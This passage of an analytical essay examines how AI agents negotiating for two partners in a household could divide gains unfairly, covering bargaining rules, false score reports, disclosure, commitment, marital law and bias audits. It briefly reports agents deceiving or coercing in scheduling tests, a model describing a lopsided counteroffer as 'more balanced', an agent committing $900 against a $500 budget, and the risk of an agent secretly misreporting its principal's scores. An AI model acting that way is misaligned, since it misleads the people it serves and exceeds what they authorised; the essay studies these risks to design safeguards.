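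Instructions mattered more in other experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on nine models. The researchers told agents how patient to be, and this instruction accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A model's provider also predicted its gains more reliably than its capability rank did, so the highest-ranked model is not always the strongest bargainer. Perhaps telling an agent to be aggressive mainly changes its tone, while telling it to be patient changes which offers it accepts.

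Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, compared negotiations between people with negotiations between agents that people had designed. The agents' results varied at least as much as the human negotiators' results. Who designed an agent mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The designer's gender and personality helped predict the outcome even though the agent had no access to them, and some of these effects were the reverse of those in human negotiations. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency". Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this work. But Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, in a small group of AI company employees who probably had more of this fluency than most people.

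Ben could therefore have an advantage even if he and Ana used the same model. He might write a precise page about what he wants and how long to hold out, while she writes two lines between meetings. He could also run more agents than she does, and ten agents searching for proposals that favour him could find terms that her single agent would not question. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can use.

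More evidence on which models win may come from Yale. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on 5 December that the university had analysed negotiations among five leading models, but did not name the models or identify the best performer.

### From strangers to partners

The price effects themselves do not carry over to a couple. Competition among several bidders pushed up some of the prices in Project Deal, whereas Ana can offer her Saturday with the car only to Ben. Winning also means something different at home, because Ben has to live with Ana's disappointment, while a seller need not care that a stranger overpaid for a ruby.

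An unnoticed gap can do more harm in a household, however, because the same two agents negotiate every week. Suppose Ana's weaker agent settles for four and a half of the ten hours of car use instead of five. Half an hour is too little to argue about on one weekend, but over a year Ana loses 26 hours to Ben. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more in retail negotiations, which is also easy to overlook once but expensive if it happens every time.

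Partners have less reason than strangers to want a ruthless agent. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology competition, entrants from more than 40 countries designed agents that negotiated with each other over 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents did better, while dominant ones claimed a larger share but created less value. Aggressive agents were also more likely to end without a deal. Ben might accept that risk when selling a bike, but at home he would have to keep living with the person his agent failed to reach a deal with.

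### How a false report pays

Ben can also gain without a better agent by reporting false scores. His true scores for P, Q, R and S are 30, 55, 57 and 95. If he reports 5, 20, 20 and 95, the Nash rule with threat points of 0 selects S, in which Ana declines the job, instead of Q, the town in between. This raises Ben's true score from 55 to 95 and lowers Ana's from 60 to 20.

| Reports | P | Q | R | S | Nash rule picks |
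|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 2,700 | 3,300 | 3,192 | 1,900 | Q |
| Ben reports 5, 20, 20, 95 | 450 | 1,200 | 1,120 | 1,900 | S |
| Ben does so, and Ana lowers S from 20 to 10 | 450 | 1,200 | 1,120 | 950 | Q |
| Ben does so, and Ana reports 95, 20, 20, 5 | 475 | 400 | 400 | 475 | P or S |

In the third row, Ana protects herself by lying too. In the last row, both exaggerate so much that the two compromises lose, leaving a tie between the options that make one of them miserable. If each partner expects the other to exaggerate, the couple can end up with this tie even though both would have been content with Q.

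Changing the rule would not help. Given Ben's false scores, the highest-sum, Kalai-Smorodinsky and worse-off-first rules all pick S too. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that if a rule uses no randomness and any of three or more options can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Ben could also get S with a less outrageous lie, by reporting 20, 31 and 33 for the first three options. If he only wanted R instead of Q, he could lower Q from 55 to 53, which could easily pass for an honest change of mind. His agent might misreport his scores in this way without telling him if he had asked it for the best possible result. To prevent that, the system should accept only scores that the partner has personally confirmed, and the agent should not be able to change them.

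A good default limits the damage a false report can do. With the earlier default, in which Ana commutes and both score 50, S is worse for her than no agreement, so Ben cannot impose it on her, whatever he reports. If he reports 5, 20, 20 and 95, the agents will find nothing that both partners prefer to commuting, and he will get 50 instead of the 55 he would have got from Q. Ana loses too, because she ends up commuting. The default also does not stop small lies. Ben can still move the result to R by lowering his reported score for Q to 54.

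The system can also check Ben's answers against each other. His true scores imply that Q is as good as a 38% chance of S and P otherwise, while his false scores imply a 17% chance. If the system asks him to choose between Q for certain and a 25% chance of S with P otherwise, his honest choice is Q, which contradicts his false scores. A careful liar would choose the gamble, so this check catches only careless liars, and honest people may resent the extra questions.

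For recurring decisions, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed a stronger remedy in 2007: limiting how often each person can claim a strong preference. Ben might be allowed to mark 13 Saturdays a year as important. If he uses one on a day he hardly cares about, he won't have it when his brother visits. The gain from lying shrinks as the number of decisions grows. But some years have 20 important Saturdays, and the limit doesn't work for decisions as rare as whether to accept a job offer.

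Another option is to show both partners the scores after they decide. Ana knows Ben well and would not believe that a score of 20 for the town in between was honest. The risk of embarrassment might discourage him from misreporting better than any formula. But showing the scores would also reveal honest ones that hurt, such as how little he wants to move for her, and he might soften those in advance. The couple should therefore choose between sealed and visible scores before either of them answers.

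### Money that spouses hide

Nobody else can verify a partner's scores, because they describe feelings, but partners also misreport facts. Suppose Ben secretly receives $600 a month on top of the couple's $6,000. If their fallbacks are equal, they split the $6,000 evenly, so Ben ends up with $3,600 and Ana with $3,000. If he had disclosed the extra money, each would have had $3,300.

Field experiments show that people hide money from their spouses, and that what they do with it depends on when the spouse finds out. In a 2009 study in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf gave married people money to allocate and varied what their spouses would know. When their choices were private, men put the money into their own accounts. When their wives would see the choice but had no part in it, men committed the money to things for their own benefit. When the couple had to talk first, men put it into their wives'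 accounts. Women as a group did not respond as strongly, but women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved like men whose wives did, which suggests that control over savings matters more than sex.

The second result suggests that if a household agent only reports each purchase to the other partner, it could encourage Ben to spend a bonus quickly on something he can't return. Asking both partners what to do with the money before either can spend it is closer to the arrangement that led the men to share.

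Carolina Castilla and Thomas Walker found related behaviour in a 2013 study in Ghana, where villagers won lottery prizes either in public or in private. Wives who won in private tended to keep the prize as cash, while husbands who won in private tended to give it away as gifts in kind. A spouse would find it hard to monitor the cash or reverse the gifts. When husbands won in public, their households invested more.

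Household members can be better informed without surveillance. Kate Ambler's 2015 experiment involved migrants in Washington and their relatives in El Salvador. The migrants sent less home when their relatives would not learn how much they had chosen to give. But the relatives' spending came closer to the migrants' wishes when the relatives knew those wishes, whether or not the migrants could see the purchases. These family members lived apart and were not all couples, but the result still suggests that Ana's agent should tell Ben what she hopes the money will be used for before anyone considers tracking his card.

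Secrecy can also protect people. In Zambia, Ashraf, Erica Field and Jean Lee offered women access to contraception either alone or together with their husbands. Women whose husbands took part were 19% less likely to seek family planning services and 27% more likely to give birth than women offered access alone. But the women offered access alone reported lower well-being, so keeping the secret seems to have harmed them too.

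### What the agents should tell each other

Even when the partners are willing to share everything, full disclosure between their agents can make the division less equal. In the simplest game in *Who Should Know What?*, one agent sells an item to another. The seller knows its cost, the buyer knows what the item is worth to it, and they alternate price offers. With coarse disclosure, they learn only whether some price would benefit both. With full disclosure, they learn the exact cost and value. If one side gets a share s of the gain, the deal scores

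4 × s × (1 − s).

This is the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1. No deal scores 0.

With four messages per negotiation, full disclosure raised the share of GPT-5.1's negotiations that ended in agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which is like moving from a 70–30 split to a 94–6 split. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for the other three. In negotiations between different models, full disclosure improved results for every pair when the possible gain was small, but worsened them for pairs that included GPT-5.1 when it was large.

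This is probably because exact figures help agents find a narrow zone of agreement, but also let them see how far they can push. In a separate trading game, full information helped nine of the ten models when there were ten goods to exchange, because finding a good combination had become harder. Household agents could therefore start by learning only whether a deal exists and what the other partner ranks highest. If they still can't find a deal, or if the decision has many parts, a mediator can look at the exact scores.

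These experiments concern bargaining positions. Ana has a stronger claim to know about shared finances, because if she signs a lease relying on Ben's income and the figure is wrong, she bears the consequences. Ben's claim to privacy is strongest where a fact affects only him. A workable test is whether Ana would have refused the agreement had she known the fact. For the holiday, she needs to know only that Ben cannot travel in the first week of June. When they decide about her job offer, his interview matters, because a new job for him could change what they would both lose by moving.

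| Information | What the other partner's agent receives |
|---|---|
| Income, shared debts and joint accounts | Totals, as the partner declares them |
| Purchases from a personal allowance | Only the agreed size of the allowance |
| Health matters or a job interview | The constraint, and the fact itself if the decision depends on it |
| The least a partner would accept | Nothing, though a mediator may learn it |
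| Money kept in case of a dangerous separation | Nothing, including any sign that it exists |

The first and last rows conflict. A frightened partner can use secrecy to save for a deposit, but a selfish one can use it to hide a bonus, and the agent cannot tell the motive from bank records. The agent should not search for undeclared money, because exposing an escape fund could put someone in danger, while a hidden bonus usually costs the other partner money. It should present Ben's total as his own declaration and never certify it as complete. If it knows that a figure is false, it should decline to give any figure. Because that refusal is a hint that money is hidden, a partner who needs secrecy for safety should keep the account secret from the agent too.

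If the partners agree to verify something, they should check the claim in dispute. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that two agents with the same fairness rule can fail to trade because they estimate values differently. In the example of the bigger desk, splitting the gain equally means that Ben pays Ana $200. If Ana's agent thinks the desk is worth $600 to him instead of $300, the same rule leads it to ask for $350, and Ben refuses. The agents then need evidence of what the desk is worth to Ben, not proof that Ana's agent followed the rule, which nobody doubts.

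### Pressure from the other agent

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure between agents in a task close to household life, with two agents scheduling a meeting for their users. The first agent won its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when told to negotiate fairly, 36.3% when told to persuade, 53.5% when told to coerce, and 69.7% when told to deceive. The agents failed to schedule a meeting in 34.9% of persuasion runs and 44.7% of coercion runs, but only 13.4% of deception runs. A shorter limit on messages may have inflated the coercion figure.

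Agents that hold firm against pressure will therefore miss some agreements, but a decent default makes this bearable. Lies are harder to resist, because the other agent may not recognise them. If Ben's agent says that he has a medical appointment on Tuesday evening, a neutral program with access to his calendar could confirm only that the evening is taken, without showing Ana the entry. This would catch a clash that the agent had invented, but not a fake appointment that Ben had entered himself.

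### Comparing the remedies

Giving both partners the same model is the simplest remedy, and the household budget can pay for it. This removes the kind of gap that Project Deal measured, but it does not equalise the instructions or the order of moves. In *Who Should Know What?*, two copies of Grok 4.7 bargained with full information and six messages. Sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when buyers did. The partners should therefore use the same patience setting and alternate who makes the first offer. If Ana prefers to keep a weaker model, added scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task) may help her. *PieArena* (2026), which tests agents on business-school negotiation cases, found that it helped weaker models most.

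Giving sealed preferences to a mediator goes further, because it can remove the bargaining. Once a program has both partners' scores, it can calculate the outcome under the Nash rule, and neither partner gains from having a more skilful agent. *Who Should Know What?* tested a mediator in its trading game and found that exact information from both sides produced nearly the best possible total, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with exact information. That mediator was designed to maximise the total rather than apply the Nash rule, so a couple would first have to choose which rule theirs should use. False scores are also a greater risk with a mediator than in a negotiation, because nobody challenges them before they enter the formula. In addition, a single company would hold the information that the partners want to keep from each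 other.

Limits on rounds are useful only if they are generous. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made that offer and 0.4% when they received it. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. But longer talks can also waste some of the gain. In the supply-contract experiment, agents took nearly three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and by the study's measure of losses from waiting, this delay wasted 21 to 34% of the possible gain. For a couple whose agents need only seconds per message, that loss is small unless an employer's deadline is approaching. A more serious problem is that when GPT-5.1 made the final permitted offer under full disclosure, it asked for more than it had before in 76.5% of cases. Ending the talks at a random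 point after, say, the sixth message would make this tactic riskier, though the study did not test that.

Approval by both people catches errors that the other remedies miss. Anthropic ran its market without human sign-off, but notes that this does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world. In a case Stanford HAI describes, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent committed to $900. The buyer could have stopped that purchase after a glance at the price. An unequal deal is harder to detect, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest, and the agent's own description may mislead. In one trade, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the change raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%.

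The approval screen should therefore show each partner the default, the best alternative that the agents rejected, and a running total of what each has received in similar decisions. Half an hour of car time looks trivial on Saturday morning, but a total showing that Ana is 11 hours behind since the spring would give her a reason to ask why. Each partner should answer alone and see the other's answer only after giving their own. For the weekly car rota, one approval a month is probably enough, because people who have to confirm every small agreement soon stop reading them.

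## Keeping agreements fair when circumstances change

Ana and Ben may both approve a deal and still want to change it a year later. Suppose they split their $6,000 a month into $2,800 for her and $3,200 for him. Under the Nash rule, they would get this split if living without cooperating were worth $2,300 to her and $2,700 to him. If Ben's prospects then improve, he may ask for more. How their agents should respond depends on how binding the couple meant the deal to be.

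### Full, limited and no commitment

Under *full commitment*, partners agree at the start on a plan for everything that might happen and keep to it, so their Pareto weights never change. Under *no commitment*, they bargain again in every period, and the weights depend on each partner's current alternatives to an agreement. Under *limited commitment*, they keep the old weights until one partner would do better without the agreement. That partner's weight then rises just enough to make staying worthwhile, and the new weights remain in place until this happens again. If no division makes staying worthwhile for both partners, cooperation ends.

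The table shows Ana's monthly share as Ben's fallback changes and hers stays at $2,300.

| Ben's fallback | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,700 at the start | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Rises to $3,000 | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,650 |
| Rises to $3,400 | $2,800 | $2,600 | $2,450 |
| Returns to $2,700 | $2,800 | $2,600 | $2,800 |

In the last row, Ben's fallback returns to its original level. Without commitment, the split does too, but under limited commitment Ana stays $200 a month worse off until her own fallback rises above $2,600. Researchers use this difference to tell the cases apart, because a past change in someone's alternatives should still affect the split today only if commitment is limited.

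Full commitment is not always desirable. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, note that spouses need some commitment to share risks and invest in their children, but that limits on commitment protect them from exploitation and let them leave a bad marriage.

### Evidence from Japan, Kenya and Europe

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, derived a formal test of commitment and rejected full commitment for American households, but could not establish which alternative was right. Better evidence came from a Japanese survey in which women report every year how much of the household's spending was for themselves, for their husbands and for the whole family. Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, combined these answers with records of wages and time use, and found that the weights moved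 towards a spouse whose wage turned out higher than expected. Only large shocks had this effect, as limited commitment predicts, and the adjustment was twice as large in the year before a divorce.

In an earlier version of the study, Lise and Yamada (2014) estimated that a large shock raising the wife's relative wage by 10% raised her weight relative to her husband's by about 2.5%. The estimate for small shocks was close to zero, but so imprecise that small shocks could have mattered just as much. Lise and Yamada attributed about 78% of the variation in weights, in a later version, to differences between households at the time of marriage. In the 2019 article, spending on the wife was about half of spending on the husband even when the spouses had identical wages. Later renegotiation is therefore unlikely to correct an imbalance that a couple creates by setting up its agents carelessly.

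Windfalls provide further evidence against full commitment. In a study of Japanese inheritances, Belloc found that heirs' partners consumed less afterwards, although the household was richer. For *Limited Insurance within the Household*, Robinson (2012) gave random payments to members of 142 married couples in Kenya. Men spent more on themselves when they received the money but not when their wives did. If the spouses had fully insured each other, the men's spending would not have depended on who received the money.

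The 2026 study by Chiappori and colleagues covers 39,804 couples in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019. It uses working hours because the surveys do not record who consumed what. The researchers predicted each person's wage growth from characteristics such as education and year of birth, and treated any difference from the prediction as news. Good news about a spouse's wages should give that spouse more power and let them work a little less, while their partner works a little more. Under limited commitment, last year's news should still have this effect.

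Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries, though in some only at the 10% level. They could not reject full commitment in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia or the United Kingdom. They did not reject limited commitment in any country at the 5% level, though Greece came closest. In most countries, a 10% rise in a person's past wage raised their weight in household decisions by at most 1%, but in Italy and Luxembourg it raised it by up to 3%.

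The evidence for limited commitment is weaker than it looks from the country count alone. When the researchers also tested whether the effects had the direction that theory predicts, they could no longer reject the hypothesis of no commitment in Hungary or the Czech Republic. They also followed couples for at most four years and included only those in which both partners had jobs, so Ana would drop out of the data if she gave up paid work for Ben's career.

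### How one decision changes the next bargain

Ben's fallback could rise by luck, but partners' joint decisions also change each other's alternatives. Basu (2006), in *Gender and Say*, shows that a household can have more than one stable outcome because power affects decisions and decisions affect power. In the job decision, the weighted sum favours moving only if Ana's weight is above 0.48. Suppose having the job would raise her weight to 0.55 and declining it would lower her weight to 0.40. The new weights would then favour whichever option the couple chose, so an agent that learned the weights from their later behaviour would endorse either choice.

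In 2003, Lundberg and Pollak applied a similar idea to couples with two careers. In their model, the couple first decides where to live and then bargains over how to share the benefits. A spouse may refuse a move that would make the couple better off, because it would weaken that spouse's position in the later bargaining. If the other spouse could make a binding promise not to exploit the advantage, the move would go ahead.

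In the money example, suppose Ana declines the job and loses the chance to build up her own earnings. Her fallback in uncooperative life drops from $2,300 to $1,900. If the couple still has $6,000 a month, the next Nash split gives her

(6,000 + 1,900 − 2,700) ÷ 2 = $2,600,

which is $200 less than before. Under limited commitment she would keep $2,800, because her weaker position does nothing to improve Ben's alternative. She loses the money only if the agents run the Nash rule again with the new figures. Software that keeps its estimates up to date could easily do this, and it would then give the couple less commitment than most European couples appear to have.

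### What a far-sighted agent would ask for

Now suppose that staying makes the couple as a whole better off by the equivalent of $300 a month. If the agents bargain again, Ana's share changes by half the difference between the couple's $300 gain and the $400 fall in her fallback, (300 − 400) ÷ 2. She loses $50 a month, so her agent should not agree to staying without protection against that loss.

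| Choice | Ana gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the job | $2,800 | $3,200 | $6,000 |
| Ana declines, and the agents bargain again | $2,750 | $3,550 | $6,300 |
| Ana declines, with her fallback frozen at $2,300 | $2,950 | $3,350 | $6,300 |

Freezing the fallback means future splits use the $2,300 she had before the decision, so both partners gain $150. Ben could achieve the same result by paying Ana $200 a month as compensation, and any payment between $50 and $350 would leave both of them better off than if she had taken the job. He could also pay in advance, for instance by moving $4,800 into savings in her name to cover two years. Ana would no longer depend on his goodwill, and the savings would raise her fallback. Paying for training that restored her earning power could do more for her than either.

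A review date is a weaker protection, because if the agents return to the split in two years and enter $1,900, Ana suffers the same loss later. At the review, the agents have to work out how much of her present position results from the decision. If she has found another good job by then, the compensation can end. If the employer that made the offer has since closed, part of her loss would have happened anyway, and it would be unfair to charge Ben for all of it. For the same reason, the frozen figure should cancel only the effect of the joint decision, so her fallback should still drop if she later cuts her hours for her own reasons.

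### When guarding each position backfires

An agent that protects its principal in this way can also do harm. Nobody can observe what Ana would have earned in the job she declined, so her agent may estimate a loss of $400 a month and Ben's agent a loss of $100. While the agents argue, the couple may miss out on a gain of $300 a month that both partners wanted.

The agents may also recommend that each partner strengthen their fallback at the couple's expense. Suppose Ben can spend $100 a month of joint money on maintaining a professional licence he does not intend to use, which raises his fallback by $300. The total falls to $5,900, but the Nash rule gives him $3,300 instead of $3,200, and Ana drops to $2,600. If her agent responds with a similar plan for her, Ana gets $2,700 and Ben $3,100, so each is $100 a month worse off than if neither had done this.

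Agents should not seek compensation for every small sacrifice. Ana may slightly weaken her prospects at work if she misses an important meeting to stay home with a feverish child. An agent that asked Ben for compensation each time would turn ordinary care into a debt and make him reluctant to accept favours. A sensible limit is to raise the issue only when a decision is likely to change someone's earning power for a year or more, such as a move, a long period of leave or a switch to part-time work. The agents can then use a formula the couple chose earlier, which leaves less to argue about. Ana should also be free to make such a sacrifice as a gift, after her agent has told her once how it may affect her earning power.

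### Partners who expect different things

Changing circumstances can also prove one partner right. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell ask how a shared agent should act for two principals who disagree about the facts, such as a couple with a domestic robot. They conclude that an efficient agent should gradually give more weight to whichever principal predicted better.

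In one illustration, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that plan in advance. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that any agent that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's preferences leaves at least one of them expecting less than they would under this plan.

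The general rule multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and move to the town in between. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben will find work there within three months, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. If he finds work, the ratio of her weight to his is 0.8 to 0.4, so her weight becomes 0.67. If he doesn't, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, and her weight becomes 0.25. Before the move, each partner expects to end up with 58% of the weight on average, so both might sign.

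Few couples should accept the full rule. Being wrong about the job market shouldn't reduce Ana's say over holidays or the flat. Ben would also gain influence if he stopped looking for work. When Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated grid world, one principal believed that the agent's moves would never fail. After a single failed move, that principal's weight fell to zero, and the agent headed for the other principal's goal. Ana could likewise lose all influence permanently if she told the agent even once that something was certain and it turned out otherwise.

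The promised gain is doubtful too. One person will get 30 and the other nothing, whatever colour the cake is. An equal split would have given them 20 each. They agreed to the bet only because at least one of them was badly mistaken. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees, so an agent should first let Ana and Ben compare their reasons. If they still disagree, it can record their forecasts and give more credence to the better forecaster's next prediction, without changing the weights on their interests. The couple can still bet a month of cooking on the outcome if they enjoy betting.

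### Fixed reviews or constant renegotiation

Agents could easily reopen an agreement every night. This would keep the split up to date, but it would remove much of the insurance that partners give each other. Suppose Ben loses some of his work for three months, and both the couple's total and his fallback fall by $1,000. If the agents bargain again at once, Ana still gets $2,800 and Ben gets $2,200, so he bears the whole loss. If the couple had agreed to keep the original percentages for a year, Ana would get $2,333 and Ben $2,667. Ana would have no reason to break that agreement, because her share would still be slightly above her fallback of $2,300, but a larger loss could push it below.

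Constant renegotiation also rewards whoever is most willing to keep raising the subject. But with fixed review dates, a partner may be stuck for months with terms that no longer make sense, or may time a new job to start the week before the review. Basing the terms on each partner's average position over the past year, rather than their position on the review date, makes such timing less useful.

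It seems reasonable to review the budget every year and chores more often, perhaps every three months. Between reviews, the agents should reopen an agreement only after an event on a list that both partners approved, such as a birth, a serious illness or a change of more than 15% in either income. This resembles the Japanese pattern, in which large shocks changed the weights and small ones did not, though couples behaving this way does not make it fair. Either partner should still be able to ask for a conversation at any time, and the rule against reopening must never prevent anyone from leaving or reporting abuse.

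### What the law will enforce

Courts provide limited help with promises made within a marriage. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), an English court refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month while he worked abroad, because it presumed that spouses do not intend such arrangements to be legally binding. *Borelli v. Brusseau* (1993), a Californian case, is closer to Ana's situation. A man who had suffered a stroke promised his wife certain property if she nursed him at home, but left it to his daughter. The court rejected the wife's claim, reasoning that spouses already owe each other care, so she had given nothing in return. Chiappori and colleagues also point out that people cannot legally commit not to divorce.

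Courts are more likely to enforce agreements about what happens after a separation. Since *Radmacher v Granatino* (2010), English courts have generally upheld them if both spouses agreed freely and understood what they meant, unless doing so would be unfair. Many American states enforce agreements made before marriage under comparable conditions, but do not let couples bargain away child support. An agent should send Ana and Ben to separate lawyers instead of drafting the document itself, because the rules differ between countries and for unmarried couples, and because two agents accepting terms overnight would be poor evidence that either person understood them.

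Joint property often protects a partner more dependably than a promise does. Lafortune and Low (2023) argue in *Collateralized Marriage* that a jointly owned home can serve as a commitment device. Marriage law divides joint assets at divorce, so the home partly insures the lower earner. If Ben wants Ana to decline the job, owning the flat jointly would protect her better than a promise recorded in the agents' log. Couples who rent do not have this option.

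Before Ana gives the employer her answer, her agent should tell her which parts of the deal she could enforce. Ben could stop paying $200 a month at any time, whereas she could use $4,800 already in her own account from the first day. But in a divorce, a court might treat those savings as joint property unless the couple had a valid agreement saying otherwise.

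## Testing whose preferences the agents serve

Ana and Ben could keep every agreement their agents reach and still not know whether the agents favour one of them. In Project Deal, people rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's, so asking the couple whether their deals are fair is not enough. A developer or auditor can learn more by running the same dispute hundreds of times and changing one fact at a time.

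In *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families manage energy at home, a participant called Nicole asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" The study notes that a voice assistant may respond more reliably to one family member than to another. People would probably notice that sooner than they would notice an agent giving one of them slightly less of what they want.

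### Swapping the partners

The tester starts with a dispute such as the job offer and writes down both partners' scores and fallbacks. The tester then writes a mirror version in which Ben has the job offer and Ana's scores, and Ana has Ben's scores. A system that relies only on the scores will choose the same option in both versions. The tester can change other facts in the same way.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result if the system is unbiased |
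|---|---|---|
| Names and sexes | Scores, fallbacks, incomes | Same option |
| Who earns more | Scores, fallbacks, total income | Same option, unless the couple's rule uses income |
| Who opened the account | Everything else | Same option |
| Whose scores come first | Everything else | Same option |
| Who has the stronger model | Everything else | Same gains for each partner |
| Who volunteers information | Everything else | Same option, after more questions to the quieter partner |

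The tester has to state the fallbacks explicitly. Otherwise the system may treat the higher earner as better able to manage alone, and the tester cannot tell whether prejudice or the bargaining rule produced the result. The first four swaps give 16 versions of each dispute. The tester should also repeat each version unchanged, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

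Tests should also vary name and sex separately. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, changes the patient's sex, name, or both, and also includes versions with both removed. It leaves out cases such as pregnancy, where changing the patient's sex would be implausible. A household test should likewise leave out recovery from childbirth but keep the rest of parental leave.

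If Ana's agent is biased, the bias probably resembles the one models show in career advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four models 80,000 queries about job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps of $1,594 to $15,915. They were also more likely to prioritize remote work and reduced hours for women, and relocation assistance for men. In the job-offer case, the same tendency would push Ana towards R (staying, with part-time remote work) and a man in her position towards P (moving to the new city). However, the candidates had expressed no preferences, so an agent that has Ana's scores may be less biased.

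Models can also be biased against men. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models descriptions of bad behaviour, such as controlling a partner's money, and changed only the sexes. In the intimate conflicts, the models' answers put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. One of the ten, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored all the answers, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Testers should still check for bias against either sex.

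A Czech study shows how other cues can confuse a swap test. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models how divorcing parents should divide their children's time when one parent had done something harmful. The parents were either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. These are the average shares that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the parent responsible:

| What the parent did | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
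|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was violent to the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Moved the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

For violence, the gap almost disappears with neutral labels, which suggests that the names caused most of it. For the move, 31 of the 41 points remain. Eve and Parent2 had both taken parental leave, earned less and come second in the text, and any of these could explain the remaining gap. A better design would give each parent each of these features equally often.

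The 68% is also strange because it is close to 100 minus 30, so the model may sometimes have given the other parent's share by mistake. The raw answers would have settled this, but Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep them. They also discarded 9% to 20% of each model's runs because they had no usable ratio. A household tester should keep every answer and check whether failures are more common for one partner.

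The safety screen also needs a swap test. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) changed only the sexes of the people in accounts of relationships, and the models' judgements shifted. Gemini was more consistent than the other models but detected less violence between partners of different sexes. Equal treatment is therefore not enough if the screen misses too many cases.

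When each partner has a personal agent, the tester can easily swap the models by running every dispute twice, once with the stronger model on Ana's side and once with it on Ben's, and comparing their gains. The tester also has to alternate which agent makes the first offer, because in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued the terms.

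Finally, the tester can vary what people want and how readily they say it. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tested a home assistant this way with 50 simulated users, each in four versions. Each version wanted either comfort or less use of the air conditioning, and either volunteered details or waited for questions. The assistant served comfort better than saving energy. In a home where Ana wants to save electricity and Ben wants to be cool, it would favour Ben even if it ignored their names and sexes.

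### Measuring gains and waste

For each run, the tester records each partner's gain over the threat point. Across all the mirrored disputes, the average gains under the two names should be equal, because each name is paired with each set of scores equally often.

Two partners can gain equally from an outcome even when another option would be better for both. The tester can measure this waste as the largest number of points that both partners could gain at once by switching to another option. If the agents fail to agree, and Ana commutes by default, which both partners scored at 50, switching to R would give Ana 6 more points and Ben 7, so the waste is 6. The four original options are all efficient, so each has a waste of zero. Because this measure cannot distinguish between them, the tester also has to report each partner's gain.

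*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) uses a similar benchmark, the largest total gain the players could have reached. It found that people and language models could reach similar totals while behaving differently. People conceded out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. An agent that accepts most offers does little harm when the other side is generous, but in a household negotiation it would let a pushier agent set the terms. The tester should therefore also count how often each agent refuses and measure which agent moves further from its first offer.

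### Changing one partner's fallback

A second test shows whether a system responds to threats. The tester keeps all the scores and Ana's fallback of 0, and raises only Ben's fallback. Under the Nash rule, the products of the gains are:

| Ben's fallback | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | 3,300 | 3,192 | 1,900 | Q |
| 30 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,512 | 1,300 | R |
| 40 | Ben refuses | 900 | 952 | 1,100 | S |

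As Ben's fallback rises, the choice changes from Q (the town in between) to R above 27, and to S (staying without the job) above about 36. Ana's score falls from 60 to 20.

The pattern across several fallbacks also helps to identify the rule that a system follows, whatever its developer says about it.

| Rule | Ben's fallback 0 | 30 | 40 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, with the fallback as threat point | Q | R | S | S |
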